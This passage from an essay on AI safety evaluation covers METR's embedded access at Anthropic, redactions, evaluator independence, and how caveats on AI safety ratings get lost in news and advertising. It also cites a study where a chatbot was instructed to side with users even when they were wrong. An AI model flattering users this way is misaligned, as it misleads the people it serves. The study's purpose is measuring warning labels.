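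In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a company's redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that companies also removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims, and that the text doesn't mark these removals. Leaving them unmarked was probably reasonable in each case, but readers had to trust METR's judgment.

### METR inside Anthropic

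On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the public can't see some of the information relevant to its safety work, because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic wants outsiders to see it. METR will look at this information and publish evidence and conclusions.

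The six METR employees can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are clearly better for readers than letting a developer's lawyers approve the text, though they don't guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

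On August 12, two months before the announcement, METR began assessing how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the resulting November assessment. Because the assessment was based on inside access, this covered nearly all the evidence that made it worth doing, and Anthropic could remove that evidence without vetoing anything.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

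METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its main measurement, from an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4 times.

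METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. The information METR saw but couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. EconoTimes quotes the policy chief of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access, but outsiders cannot repeat an analysis without the data.

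METR was unusually open about all this. Its redaction summary comes before the findings, and a table lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed two things that a less careful evaluator would have left out:

- Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This happened midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Without the disclosure, some readers would have assumed that METR had looked and found nothing wrong.
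- One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The word "redacted" alone would not have told readers how serious the redactions were. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 also had redactions. Sato listed them, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none affected METR's conclusions. The conclusions of the November assessment, however, rested mostly on the missing material. A report should state how far its conclusions depend on what the developer removed.

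### How developers presented outside evaluation

Comparing the evaluator's words with the developer's, the usual way to detect spin, doesn't work for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had the chance to edit the text that appears in its system card. A reader will find that the two match, but this doesn't show what METR would have written alone.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a better comparison because METR read a private version. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

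METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was accurate if the central estimate was, but its main message was a difference from two that was far too small to measure. METR's own interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, shows how rough such estimates are.

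Anyone who read only the first half of METR's verdict on that report could also mistake it for an endorsement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but adds in the same sentence that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's verdict in May was also split between Anthropic's conclusion and the evidence for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses whether the developer supplied enough information for each major claim, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. This format is good for limiting an implied endorsement because readers can see that METR's agreement is only one of three judgments. The review also states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to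 leave certain non-public evidence out of its report. Readers might otherwise have assumed that METR approved of the omission.

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors", who would give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risks.

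In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the terms were much narrower than the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, published its own limits. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

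OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements on what they learn informally. Those are real concessions, but an employee with something awkward to report may well keep quiet if the company will know about the conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

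Someone who remembers the September promise and sees that four respected organisations now work with OpenAI will probably believe those organisations have the access Altman described. To correct that belief, they would have to look up the assessors' own published terms, and few people will.

Most models come with much less information than this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. About three-quarters had safety-specific fields, but developers often filled these with broad disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests or observed failures. People used to skipping such disclaimers may also skip METR's note on independence, although it contains specific facts.

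### Government institutes

A government tester's name carries more weight than a nonprofit's, because people expect governments to approve things. The UK's AI Security Institute addresses this by stating that its tests are not government safety certificates. Like the most successful wording in the T-shirt experiments, this statement denies the exact belief a reader is likely to form.

The US standards institute, NIST, routinely includes a notice in its publications that naming a commercial product does not imply that NIST recommends or endorses it. Because the notice is much the same whether the subject is a laboratory chemical or a language model, it is easy to ignore, like the disclaimer on dietary supplements.

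Both statements appear in the institutes' own publications, but a company that announces "tested by the UK government" can leave them out unless the access agreement says otherwise. The agreement is therefore the best place to require the company to include them, because it is negotiated while the institute still has something the developer wants.

### How independent the evaluators are

The word "independent" can work as an endorsement. In its summary of an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) attributed METR's main finding to "an independent monitoring group" without mentioning the redactions. Huo (2026) was more cautious in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September report for NPR, noting many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

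Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. By August 2026 it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Its operational independence is weaker, because it can't do this work without access that Anthropic grants and can withdraw. METR itself notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

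Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with the criteria. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Where the money goes determines whether this makes Accenture dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

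Personal ties are a separate complaint. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for being close to the effective altruism movement. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An evaluator can easily state how much it was paid, but readers will struggle to judge how much a friendship matters.

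### Whether limited testing informs people or lends credibility

The harshest critic of the arrangement at Anthropic, Gyges (2026), thinks disclosure can't fix it, and answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff for such a role, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and would fail the independence rules for accountants, which treat an auditor who has lived with or dated the people under audit as conflicted. In Gyges's view, presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Gyges praised METR's candour, so the objection is to what its presence lets Anthropic claim.

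The opposing view is that partial information is better than none, and METR's reports give it some support. If METR served only to make Anthropic look good, it would hardly have written that a risk report didn't support its own conclusion, that models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, or that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. The public would probably know none of this without METR.

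How much people can learn from a limited test depends on how likely it was to find a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If a short test would catch such a fault only 20% of the time, a clean result would lower that chance to about 26%. If a deeper assessment would catch it 80% of the time, a clean result would lower it to about 8%. These numbers are invented and assume that neither test raises false alarms. A reader who hears "tested by METR" and concludes that the fault is almost certainly absent would be far too confident if METR had run only the short test.

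Gyges is therefore most persuasive about announcements. A company that names its evaluators before they have reported anything gains credibility without giving readers any findings. The case for limited testing is strongest once a report includes a result that could have embarrassed the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing evaluations to produce such results, by having evaluators publicly verify or falsify specific safety claims the developer has made. Readers are unlikely to mistake a finding like "Anthropic claims X, and we could not confirm it" for praise.

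An evaluator that wants to inform people without lending undeserved credibility could follow two rules. It should decline work so restricted that it would probably miss a serious problem. It should also refuse to let a developer announce the partnership until there is a finding to publish with it. Small evaluators that insisted on the second rule could lose work to less demanding ones, so evaluators would have to adopt it together, or governments would have to require it.

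### Statements a report needs

The wording below is invented, but most of it describes things that happened in METR's 2026 evaluations. An evaluator should use only the statements that are true of the particular report, because readers learn to ignore a notice that is the same in every report.

| Statement | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| "We did not approve this model, and we had no power to stop its release." | The model passed |
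| "We assessed one version for one kind of risk. We did not assess later versions or other risks." | The finding covers the whole product |
| "Most of our evidence came from the developer. We ran a few tests of our own over 10 working days." | The evaluator measured everything itself |
| "Tests this short could easily miss a serious problem." | No problem found means no problem |
| "The developer removed evidence that our main conclusion depends on, so readers cannot check it." | The published evidence is enough to support the conclusion |
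| "We planned to check how the developer divides its computing power. It withdrew permission before we reached a conclusion." | Anything the report doesn't mention is fine |
| "The developer did not pay us, but it gives us free use of its models and can end our access." | The evaluator risks nothing by being critical |

The seven statements total just over a hundred words, so they fit above the findings. If the developer's system card has room for only one, it should be the statement about approval. But if the developer removed evidence that the conclusion depends on, the card also needs the statement about that removal.

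## Keeping the caveat attached when others quote the rating

A caveat above an evaluator's findings reaches only people who open the report. Many others will hear about the rating from a headline, an advert or a supplier's sales team, and whoever passes it on chooses which parts to repeat.

Caveats can disappear quickly as a ranking is passed along. Suppose a reporter writes up a ranking, a salesperson repeats it to a buyer, and the buyer mentions it to a manager. If each person who hears the caveat passes it on 60% of the time, only 22% of managers will hear it. Even if the caveat completely undoes the implied endorsement for everyone who hears it, it will undo only 22% of the endorsement among managers overall. If each person passes it on 90% of the time, perhaps because it is in the same sentence as the ranking, 73% of managers will hear it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate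 how a modest caveat that people repeat can do more good than a stronger one that they drop.

### What five news stories kept

Reporters covering the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index could lead with the winner, the low grades or the criticism of the industry. Five stories from established outlets show what some of them chose.

Two stories led with broken promises: Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* and Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short web item for a radio programme. eNCA and Digital Journal (2026) both ran a third story, by the news agency AFP, under the headline *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, so the two count once. The other stories, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek, both included the C+ in their headlines.

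| Story | Headline | First paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Neither rank nor grade | Neither |
| Iowa Public Radio | Neither | Neither (summary line) |
| AFP, in eNCA | Neither | Rank only |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Rank and low grade | Rank only |
| eWeek | Low grade only | Rank and low grade |

No headline named the winner without mentioning the low grade. The first paragraphs did worse, because three gave the rank but only eWeek's also gave the grade. AFP added in the same sentence as the rank that the industry was failing to combat "existential" threats, but didn't give the C+ until the fifth paragraph. When Axios reported that Anthropic came first, it said in the same sentence that the company had "received only a C+ overall".

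Five stories can't show how often the press separates a rank from its grade. They do show that it happens even in critical coverage.

The headlines about weakened promises have an advantage over "Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index" because they put criticism of the leading companies first. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the top four in the ranking, for weakening or dropping commitments to pause development, and Axios readers were given that criticism before the ranking. The disadvantage is that a buyer who reads only the headline doesn't learn how the companies compare.

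Headlines about the previous edition also favoured bad news. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) named no winner. The headline of *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) also named no winner, but singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for some of the worst grades possible. It also called the rating "an existential safety index", although existential safety was only one of its domains. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* exaggerated the result more, since the index graded companies largely on their safety practices and was not designed to identify the most harmful AI. A rater that checks only for undeserved praise will miss distortions like these.

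### Limits and errors in the coverage

All four full-length stories on the summer edition reported that the grades drew on public information and company disclosures. None mentioned that the institute could not verify individual company claims, a limitation it put on page 14 of its report.

Reporters also added their own caveats. eWeek noted that the grades did not reflect changes after June 3 and did not come from an independent audit of AI systems in use. Axios pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. It also printed Mistral's objection that the index penalises open-source efforts. Since these reporters were willing to qualify the grades, they might also have included the limitations the institute itself stated if those had been easier to find.

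AFP also got the ranking wrong, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth when the Future of Life Institute had them the other way round. Earlier in the same story, AFP had correctly placed DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeated the mistake, even though it had reported DeepSeek's F and score of 0.47 a few paragraphs earlier. A reader of either story could conclude that DeepSeek had beaten Alibaba Cloud, and no caveat about what the grades mean would correct that.

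### Which of the institute's words survived

The Future of Life Institute's web page lists "Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind stay on top" as the first key finding and the retreat from earlier commitments as the sixth. The institute used the same order in its newsletter, *The most urgent warning shot yet*, which goes to more than 60,000 subscribers. Axios and Iowa Public Radio led with the sixth finding, while AFP and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opened with the first.

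The institute could have made the rank and the grade harder to separate by opening with "No company scored above a C+, and Anthropic came first". It would have lost nothing by doing so, and a reporter in a hurry could have copied the sentence.

Loose wording gets copied too. Krishan repeated the institute's C- as the ceiling for existential safety, while eWeek gave the D+ from the table.

Media outlets preserved quotations from named people especially well. Axios and Krishan's newsletter both quote Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeats word for word Stuart Russell's complaint, from the institute's page, that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." Reporters freely shorten a rater's prose, but they are reluctant to alter what a person said. A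 rater could therefore ask a reviewer to put the main caveat into a short quotation, such as "Anthropic came first, but it is nowhere near safe enough."

### How IBM quoted a transparency score

A company quoting its own rating has more reason than a reporter to leave out a caveat. IBM's use of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good example. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile the index, which scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95 for its Granite models, 23 points ahead of the next best.

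The score is good evidence that IBM discloses more than the other developers in the index, but weak evidence that Granite is safe, because a developer can fully document a model with poor safeguards.

IBM's earlier claims were close to the result. After the May 2024 edition, IBM (2024) called Granite "one of the most transparent LLMs in the world" in a press release. That was fair, since CIO Dive reported that Granite had beaten larger names, including Microsoft, though it was not the highest scorer among the 14 providers. When IBM later announced that Granite had met ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, it cited a "top five rank" in the index.

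The claims about Granite grew as its score rose. In December 2025, IBM Research announced that Granite "tops Stanford's list as the world's most transparent model". Granite did top the list, but the list doesn't include every model in the world. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers prepared initial reports for some of the others, including Anthropic and Mistral.

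IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* goes further by presenting the score, together with the ISO certificate and other outside validation, as "credentials to back up the sales pitch". It ends by telling businesses they can depend on the models "whatever their business needs", and it mentions no limits to what the index measures. The page also describes how IBM filters its training data and has outsiders attack its models, so the claim to be responsible doesn't rest on the index alone. Elsewhere, IBM cites the score as evidence of "industry-leading trust and transparency standards", although the researchers didn't measure trust.

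IBM reported its score correctly, but the surrounding text went from "transparent" to "responsible" to something that businesses can depend on. A rule requiring companies to quote ratings accurately would therefore have changed little. A better rule would require them to describe the result only in the rating's own terms. IBM could then call Granite first for transparency but couldn't use the score to call it responsible.

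This rule would be less useful to a rater with "safety" in its name, because a company that came first in the AI Safety Index could call itself first for safety without changing the wording.

### Ratings in purchasing documents

Purchasing forms can remove a caveat because they often have room for only one value. Suppose a hospital accepts bids only from AI developers with at least a C in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would qualify. The hospital would be treating a grade that the institute considers inadequate as a pass, and people who later read "meets safety requirement" might never learn the grade.

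Resellers can quote the rating too. A firm that builds a medical product on Anthropic's model could advertise "AI from the top-rated company for safety", even though the institute has never looked at the product.

eWeek sensibly treats the index as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves rather than a ranking of products. It tells purchasing and security teams to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing where available, incident-handling procedures, plans for monitoring after release, and explanations of any important changes to safety commitments. To answer, a supplier has to show evidence about the product on offer, which a company's grade can't provide.

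A rater could publish questions like these on one page for buyers, with a sentence such as "We have not set a passing grade, so please do not use a C as one." It should also give the grades an expiry date. A hospital choosing a supplier in December 2026 would rely on evidence from before June 3, and the developer may have replaced its models since then.

### Remembering the rating and forgetting the caveat

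Readers can also remember a rating but forget its caveat. Psychologists call one form of this the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget their reason for discounting it. They first reported it in the 1940s, after studying soldiers who had watched US Army films. Later researchers often had trouble reproducing it, so raters should treat it as a risk rather than a certainty.

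In an invented example, readers score a developer 50 out of 100 when it is not listed and 60 when it is. A caveat lowers the score to 53, so the share undone is 0.7. A month later, the listing still adds 6 points, but readers have nearly forgotten the caveat, which now takes away only 1. Their score has risen from 53 to 55 without any new information, and the share undone has dropped to 0.17.

Opinion can rise like this only if the caveat lowered it at first, so a caveat that fails on the first day is a different problem. The listing must also leave a lasting impression, and the caveat's effect must fade by more points than the listing's.

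The caveat can come to undo a smaller share of the listing's effect even if opinion never rises. Suppose opinion is 50 without the listing, and the listing's effect falls from 10 points to 4 while the caveat's falls from 7 to 2. Opinion then drops from 53 to 52, but the share undone falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

AI safety ratings seem likely to lose their caveats because "Anthropic came first" is shorter and easier to remember than a paragraph about unverified company claims. People also choose employers and suppliers over weeks or months, which gives them time to forget the caveat. They may remember a C+ longer than a separate caveat because the grade is part of the result, though they could still remember the ranking and forget the grade. The most reliable precaution is to repeat the caveat where people make the decision, such as on a job listing or in a purchasing guide.

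### Putting the limits inside the graphic

The lead image of eWeek's story was a screenshot of the institute's scorecard, so readers saw the text inside that image but not the rest of the web page. A caveat should therefore go between the company names and the grades, where nobody can crop it out without spoiling the table, rather than under the grades, where it is easier to lose.

Such an image has room for about a dozen words, for example "No company here is adequately safe. Evidence up to June 3, 2026." Raters that give reporters press kits, as Gray Swan does, could supply only versions with the caveat. Those that publish data files could put the limit in the column heading, using "Grade (mostly public evidence)" instead of "Grade".

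The rater should also write the sentence it wants companies to use:

> Anthropic ranked first of nine companies, with a C+. The Future of Life Institute considers none of them adequately safe.

Companies may well refuse to print this. But if Anthropic advertised only the first three words, anyone could compare the advert with the approved version and see what was missing.

### Licences, certification marks and advertising bans

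A rater can set conditions on the use of its logo, graphics and text. A licence could require a company to show the grade with the rank, keep the date, and stop using the material when the next edition comes out. But copyright doesn't protect bare facts, so a company needs no licence to write that it "ranked first in the AI Safety Index".

A contract can go further, because a company can promise not to quote the rating without its caveat. A rater is best placed to ask for that promise when the company wants something from it, such as a chance to answer a survey or check a draft. But raters that depend on companies' cooperation may have little bargaining power. The share of companies agreeing to submit transparency reports fell from 74% to 30%, which suggests that many would decline to take part if asked for this promise. The incentive to refuse would be strongest for companies with the most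 to gain from advertising a result.

A certification mark provides firmer legal control, since its owner can act against companies that display it without permission. In the United States, the owner must also control how the mark is used and can't refuse to certify a product that meets its standard, so a mark suits a minimum standard better than a scorecard. People also take a seal as approval, which a cautious rater wants to avoid. Registering a mark just to stop companies from overstating a C+ would probably do more harm than good.

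A rater can instead forbid all commercial use of its results. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, barred companies from using its ratings in advertising for decades. Such a ban protects the rater from suspicion that it praises companies in return for publicity, but it is hard to enforce against plain quotation. In 1983 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had stopped Regina, a vacuum cleaner maker, from quoting Consumer Reports in television adverts. The court thought the quotation was probably fair use. Regina's adverts did carry a caveat, a line stating that Consumer Reports did not endorse its products.

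A complete ban also hurts readers, because it discourages companies from quoting results fairly. For a scorecard on which every company does badly, it seems better to allow companies to quote the full approved sentence but nothing shorter. This rule gives the rater a clear basis for objecting to an advert that shortens the sentence, even where the rater has no legal power to stop it.

### When quoting a rating becomes a safety claim

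Advertising law covers some of what a licence can't. In the United States, a company needs evidence for the claims that reasonable people take from its adverts, including implied ones. "Ranked first in the AI Safety Index" is literally true of Anthropic. If many people took it to mean that Anthropic's models are safe, the company could need evidence for that too, and its C+ from reviewers who consider the whole industry inadequate would be poor evidence.

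A company that quotes its rank would be safer if it also included its grade and the institute's view of the industry. Even that may not be enough, as the turkey adverts in the FTC's copy test showed.

Under the FTC's endorsement guides, advertisers also should not distort an endorser's opinion by rewording the endorsement or presenting it out of context. A company that quoted "comparatively detailed safety framework" from the institute's comments on Anthropic, but left out the recommendation that Anthropic restore its pause commitments, would risk distorting the institute's opinion.

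These rules apply to companies that use a rating to sell something, not to a newspaper that reports who came first or a customer who repeats it. Enforcement is also slow, because somebody has to notice the advert and persuade a regulator to act. A rater can help by keeping dated copies of its approved wording and of adverts that depart from it. Under separate rules, a company that mentions a rating to investors must not leave out facts that would make the statement misleading.

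### Correcting misquotations

A fast correction is the best remedy for errors in news stories. The AFP error reached at least two outlets' websites, and a third publication repeated it. A rater that checks the agency's story within an hour or two of publication can ask for one correction before other outlets copy the mistake. After that, the rater has to contact each outlet separately, and some will never reply.

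The rater should correct errors that favour a company as quickly as those that hurt it. Mistral had good reason to contest its last place, but DeepSeek benefited from being moved up from eighth to fifth, so it had no reason to complain.

Companies' claims need a more public response. When a company uses the rater's results misleadingly, the rater could give it a few days to fix the claim, then quote the claim beside the approved wording on a public page if it doesn't. Few buyers will visit the page, but reporters and rival companies might, and the threat of appearing on it may persuade a marketing team to add the missing grade.

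## Testing whether the caveat works before publication

A rater has limited control over how others quote its caveat, but it can test before publication how the caveat affects readers. It shouldn't rely on its own judgement to predict this. At the FTC's workshop on evaluating disclosures, *Putting Disclosures to the Test*, a speaker who had studied privacy notices for over a decade said that results often contradicted the researchers' own intuitions.

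No one seems to have published an experiment that attaches a caveat to a rating of an AI developer and measures what readers then believe. But researchers have tested warnings about chatbots and labels that praise or grade AI products. Those studies give a rough idea of how large the effects could be and which questions a rater should ask.

### Experiments on AI labels and warnings

The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues comes closest to measuring a listing effect for AI. They described invented AI systems to 846 adults, nearly all living in the UK. Some participants read that a panel of experts had certified the system as trustworthy.

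| Average answer, from 1 to 7 | Certified | Not certified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system's competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 0.79 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 0.64 |

A scorecard would probably produce smaller differences than these. The researchers told the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label", which gave people a reason to think worse of it. The label also contained only good news.

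How researchers recruit people may matter even more. The second experiment recruited 232 people through social media and direct messages, and the same label raised their trust in the system's competence by 2.63 points, more than three times as much as in the first. The two experiments differed in other ways, but a rater that tests a caveat on its own followers could badly misjudge the effect.

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a label that could also be negative. A hundred people in Germany and Austria saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green traffic light for trustworthiness, or with no label. Trust and intention to use rose from red to green, and people rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. On the food labels, by contrast, a B or C often made a product look better than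 an ungraded claim did. The traffic light may have avoided this because it always showed all three levels.

Pfeuffer's labels did not affect what people thought of the brands. That is only weak evidence that a product's rating won't spread to its maker, because people saw each of the 16 invented logos just once before judging it.

The best model for a caveat test is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this harms relationships and well-being.

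The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered both trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably change whether people thought they had been in the right or intended to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI system without reducing its influence, but their results support this less firmly than their title suggests. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to the smaller changes in perception. The researchers had also decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15, and for this belief they couldn't do so with either warning. Their conclusion has stronger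 support for making amends, where the harshest warning met their standard for a negligible effect.

Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes a clearer case of a label that people believed but weren't influenced by. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies that were attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert, or unlabeled. Most believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive with or without them.

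Other results depend on what the researchers asked. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), warnings inside a chat made people examine individual answers more closely but didn't change their overall trust in chatbots. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording didn't significantly change how people judged specific situations, but "trustworthy" made the technology seem more benevolent. A rater that asks only one question could therefore miss the effect it cares about.

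### What American courts expect of a disclaimer

American judges have been deciding for decades whether disclaimers work, mostly in trademark disputes about whether one company seems to have another's approval. The appeals court that let Regina quote Consumer Reports in 1983 was willing to rely on a disclaimer. Four years later, in a dispute between the television channels HBO and Showtime, the same court changed its approach and ruled that a company whose advertising was likely to confuse people had a "heavy burden" to show that a disclaimer would significantly reduce the confusion.

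Other appeals courts have adopted this rule, according to Beebe and colleagues. McDermott Will & Emery's *Effective Disclaimer Required to Avoid Likelihood of Confusion* (2005) describes a later example, in which a food company could be barred from referring to Weight Watchers' "Points" on its packaging unless it proved that its disclaimer worked. Claims of false endorsement under the same federal law also depend on confusion about sponsorship or approval, so similar surveys are relevant to them.

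The 1987 ruling quoted Jacoby and Raskopf's advice to test disclaimers with empirical studies. The advice was good, but their own jersey survey used a badly chosen question about permission and helped persuade courts that disclaimers rarely work.

These rules don't bind a rater that writes a caveat about its own scorecard, but the courts' standard is useful. Courts consider how many people are still confused, not how much confusion the disclaimer removed, and they generally find infringement only if at least 20% to 30% of the relevant people are confused. The fine print in the T-shirt experiments would fail in many courts because more than a quarter of shoppers were still confused, while the click box would pass. A rater could require that fewer than 20% of readers think it approves of a developer.

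In a survey from another trademark case, Jacoby and Szybillo gave 300 doctors and 300 pharmacists one of three versions of a 12-page brochure from a company related to the German drug maker Schering AG. One version had a footnote on page 3 stating that Schering AG was not connected with the American company Schering. Another had no footnote, and the third left out the word "not", so the footnote stated that the companies were connected. Answers did not differ significantly between the three versions.

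Jacoby and Szybillo blamed the weakness of words like "not". Beebe and colleagues argue more convincingly that most people never noticed the footnote. A rater can use their method by showing a small extra group a caveat with its meaning reversed, then telling them the truth. If this group answers like everyone else, hardly anyone is reading the caveat.

### Running the copy test

The FTC says some methods are better than others for testing whether people notice, understand or use a disclosure. The procedure below focuses on decisions and beliefs, because people may notice and understand a caveat and still not change what they decide or believe.

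1. Recruit people who make the decision that the rating is supposed to inform, such as those who choose software for their employers or are looking for jobs in AI.
2. Randomly assign each person to one version of the page: the scorecard without the developer, the scorecard with it, the scorecard with it and the caveat, or the scorecard with it and a separate warning. Keep everything else the same, and don't tell the first group that a developer is missing.
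3. Let people read for as long as they like, then take the page away.
4. Ask them to choose between the developer's AI assistant, a rival's and neither. Then ask how safe the developer's models are, from 1 to 7. Ask last whether the rater approves of the developer, because that question reveals what the test is about.
5. Ask about something the page doesn't cover, such as whether the rater likes the developer's customer service. People who answer yes are guessing or extending a general good impression. If 45% think the rater approves of the developer and 15% think it likes the customer service, only about 30% probably got the idea of approval from the page.
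6. Ask the same questions two weeks later without showing the page again, in case people remember the grade and forget the caveat.
7. Decide before collecting any data what result the caveat needs to pass, as Derby and Levy did for the food labels, and publish the plan.

The rater should test the caveat by comparing the opinions of people who see it with those of people who don't, rather than by asking people how much it influenced them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people how much disclaimers on short pieces of advice influenced them. They rated the influence at 3.23 to 3.40 out of 5 when there was a disclaimer, and still at 3.12 when there was none. The study is small and weak in other ways, but this result is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates.

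### A worked example

Suppose the four groups give these average answers to the safety question. The numbers are invented, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, similar to the spread of intentions to use AI in the British experiment.

| Version of the page | Average, from 1 to 7 | Change from listing alone | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer not listed | 4.0 | | |
| Listed | 4.6 | | |
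| Listed with a caveat | 4.4 | −0.2 | 0.33 |
| Listed with a separate warning | 4.2 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

The listing raises the score by 0.6, from 4.0 to 4.6, and the caveat lowers it by 0.2, to 4.4, so the caveat undoes a third of the rise.

The rater has to decide how many people to recruit before it knows any of this. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a caveat effect of 0.2 points, using the usual 5% level of significance. The 5% level contributes 1.96 to the formula and the 80% chance contributes 0.84:

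people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.4 / 0.2)² ≈ 770

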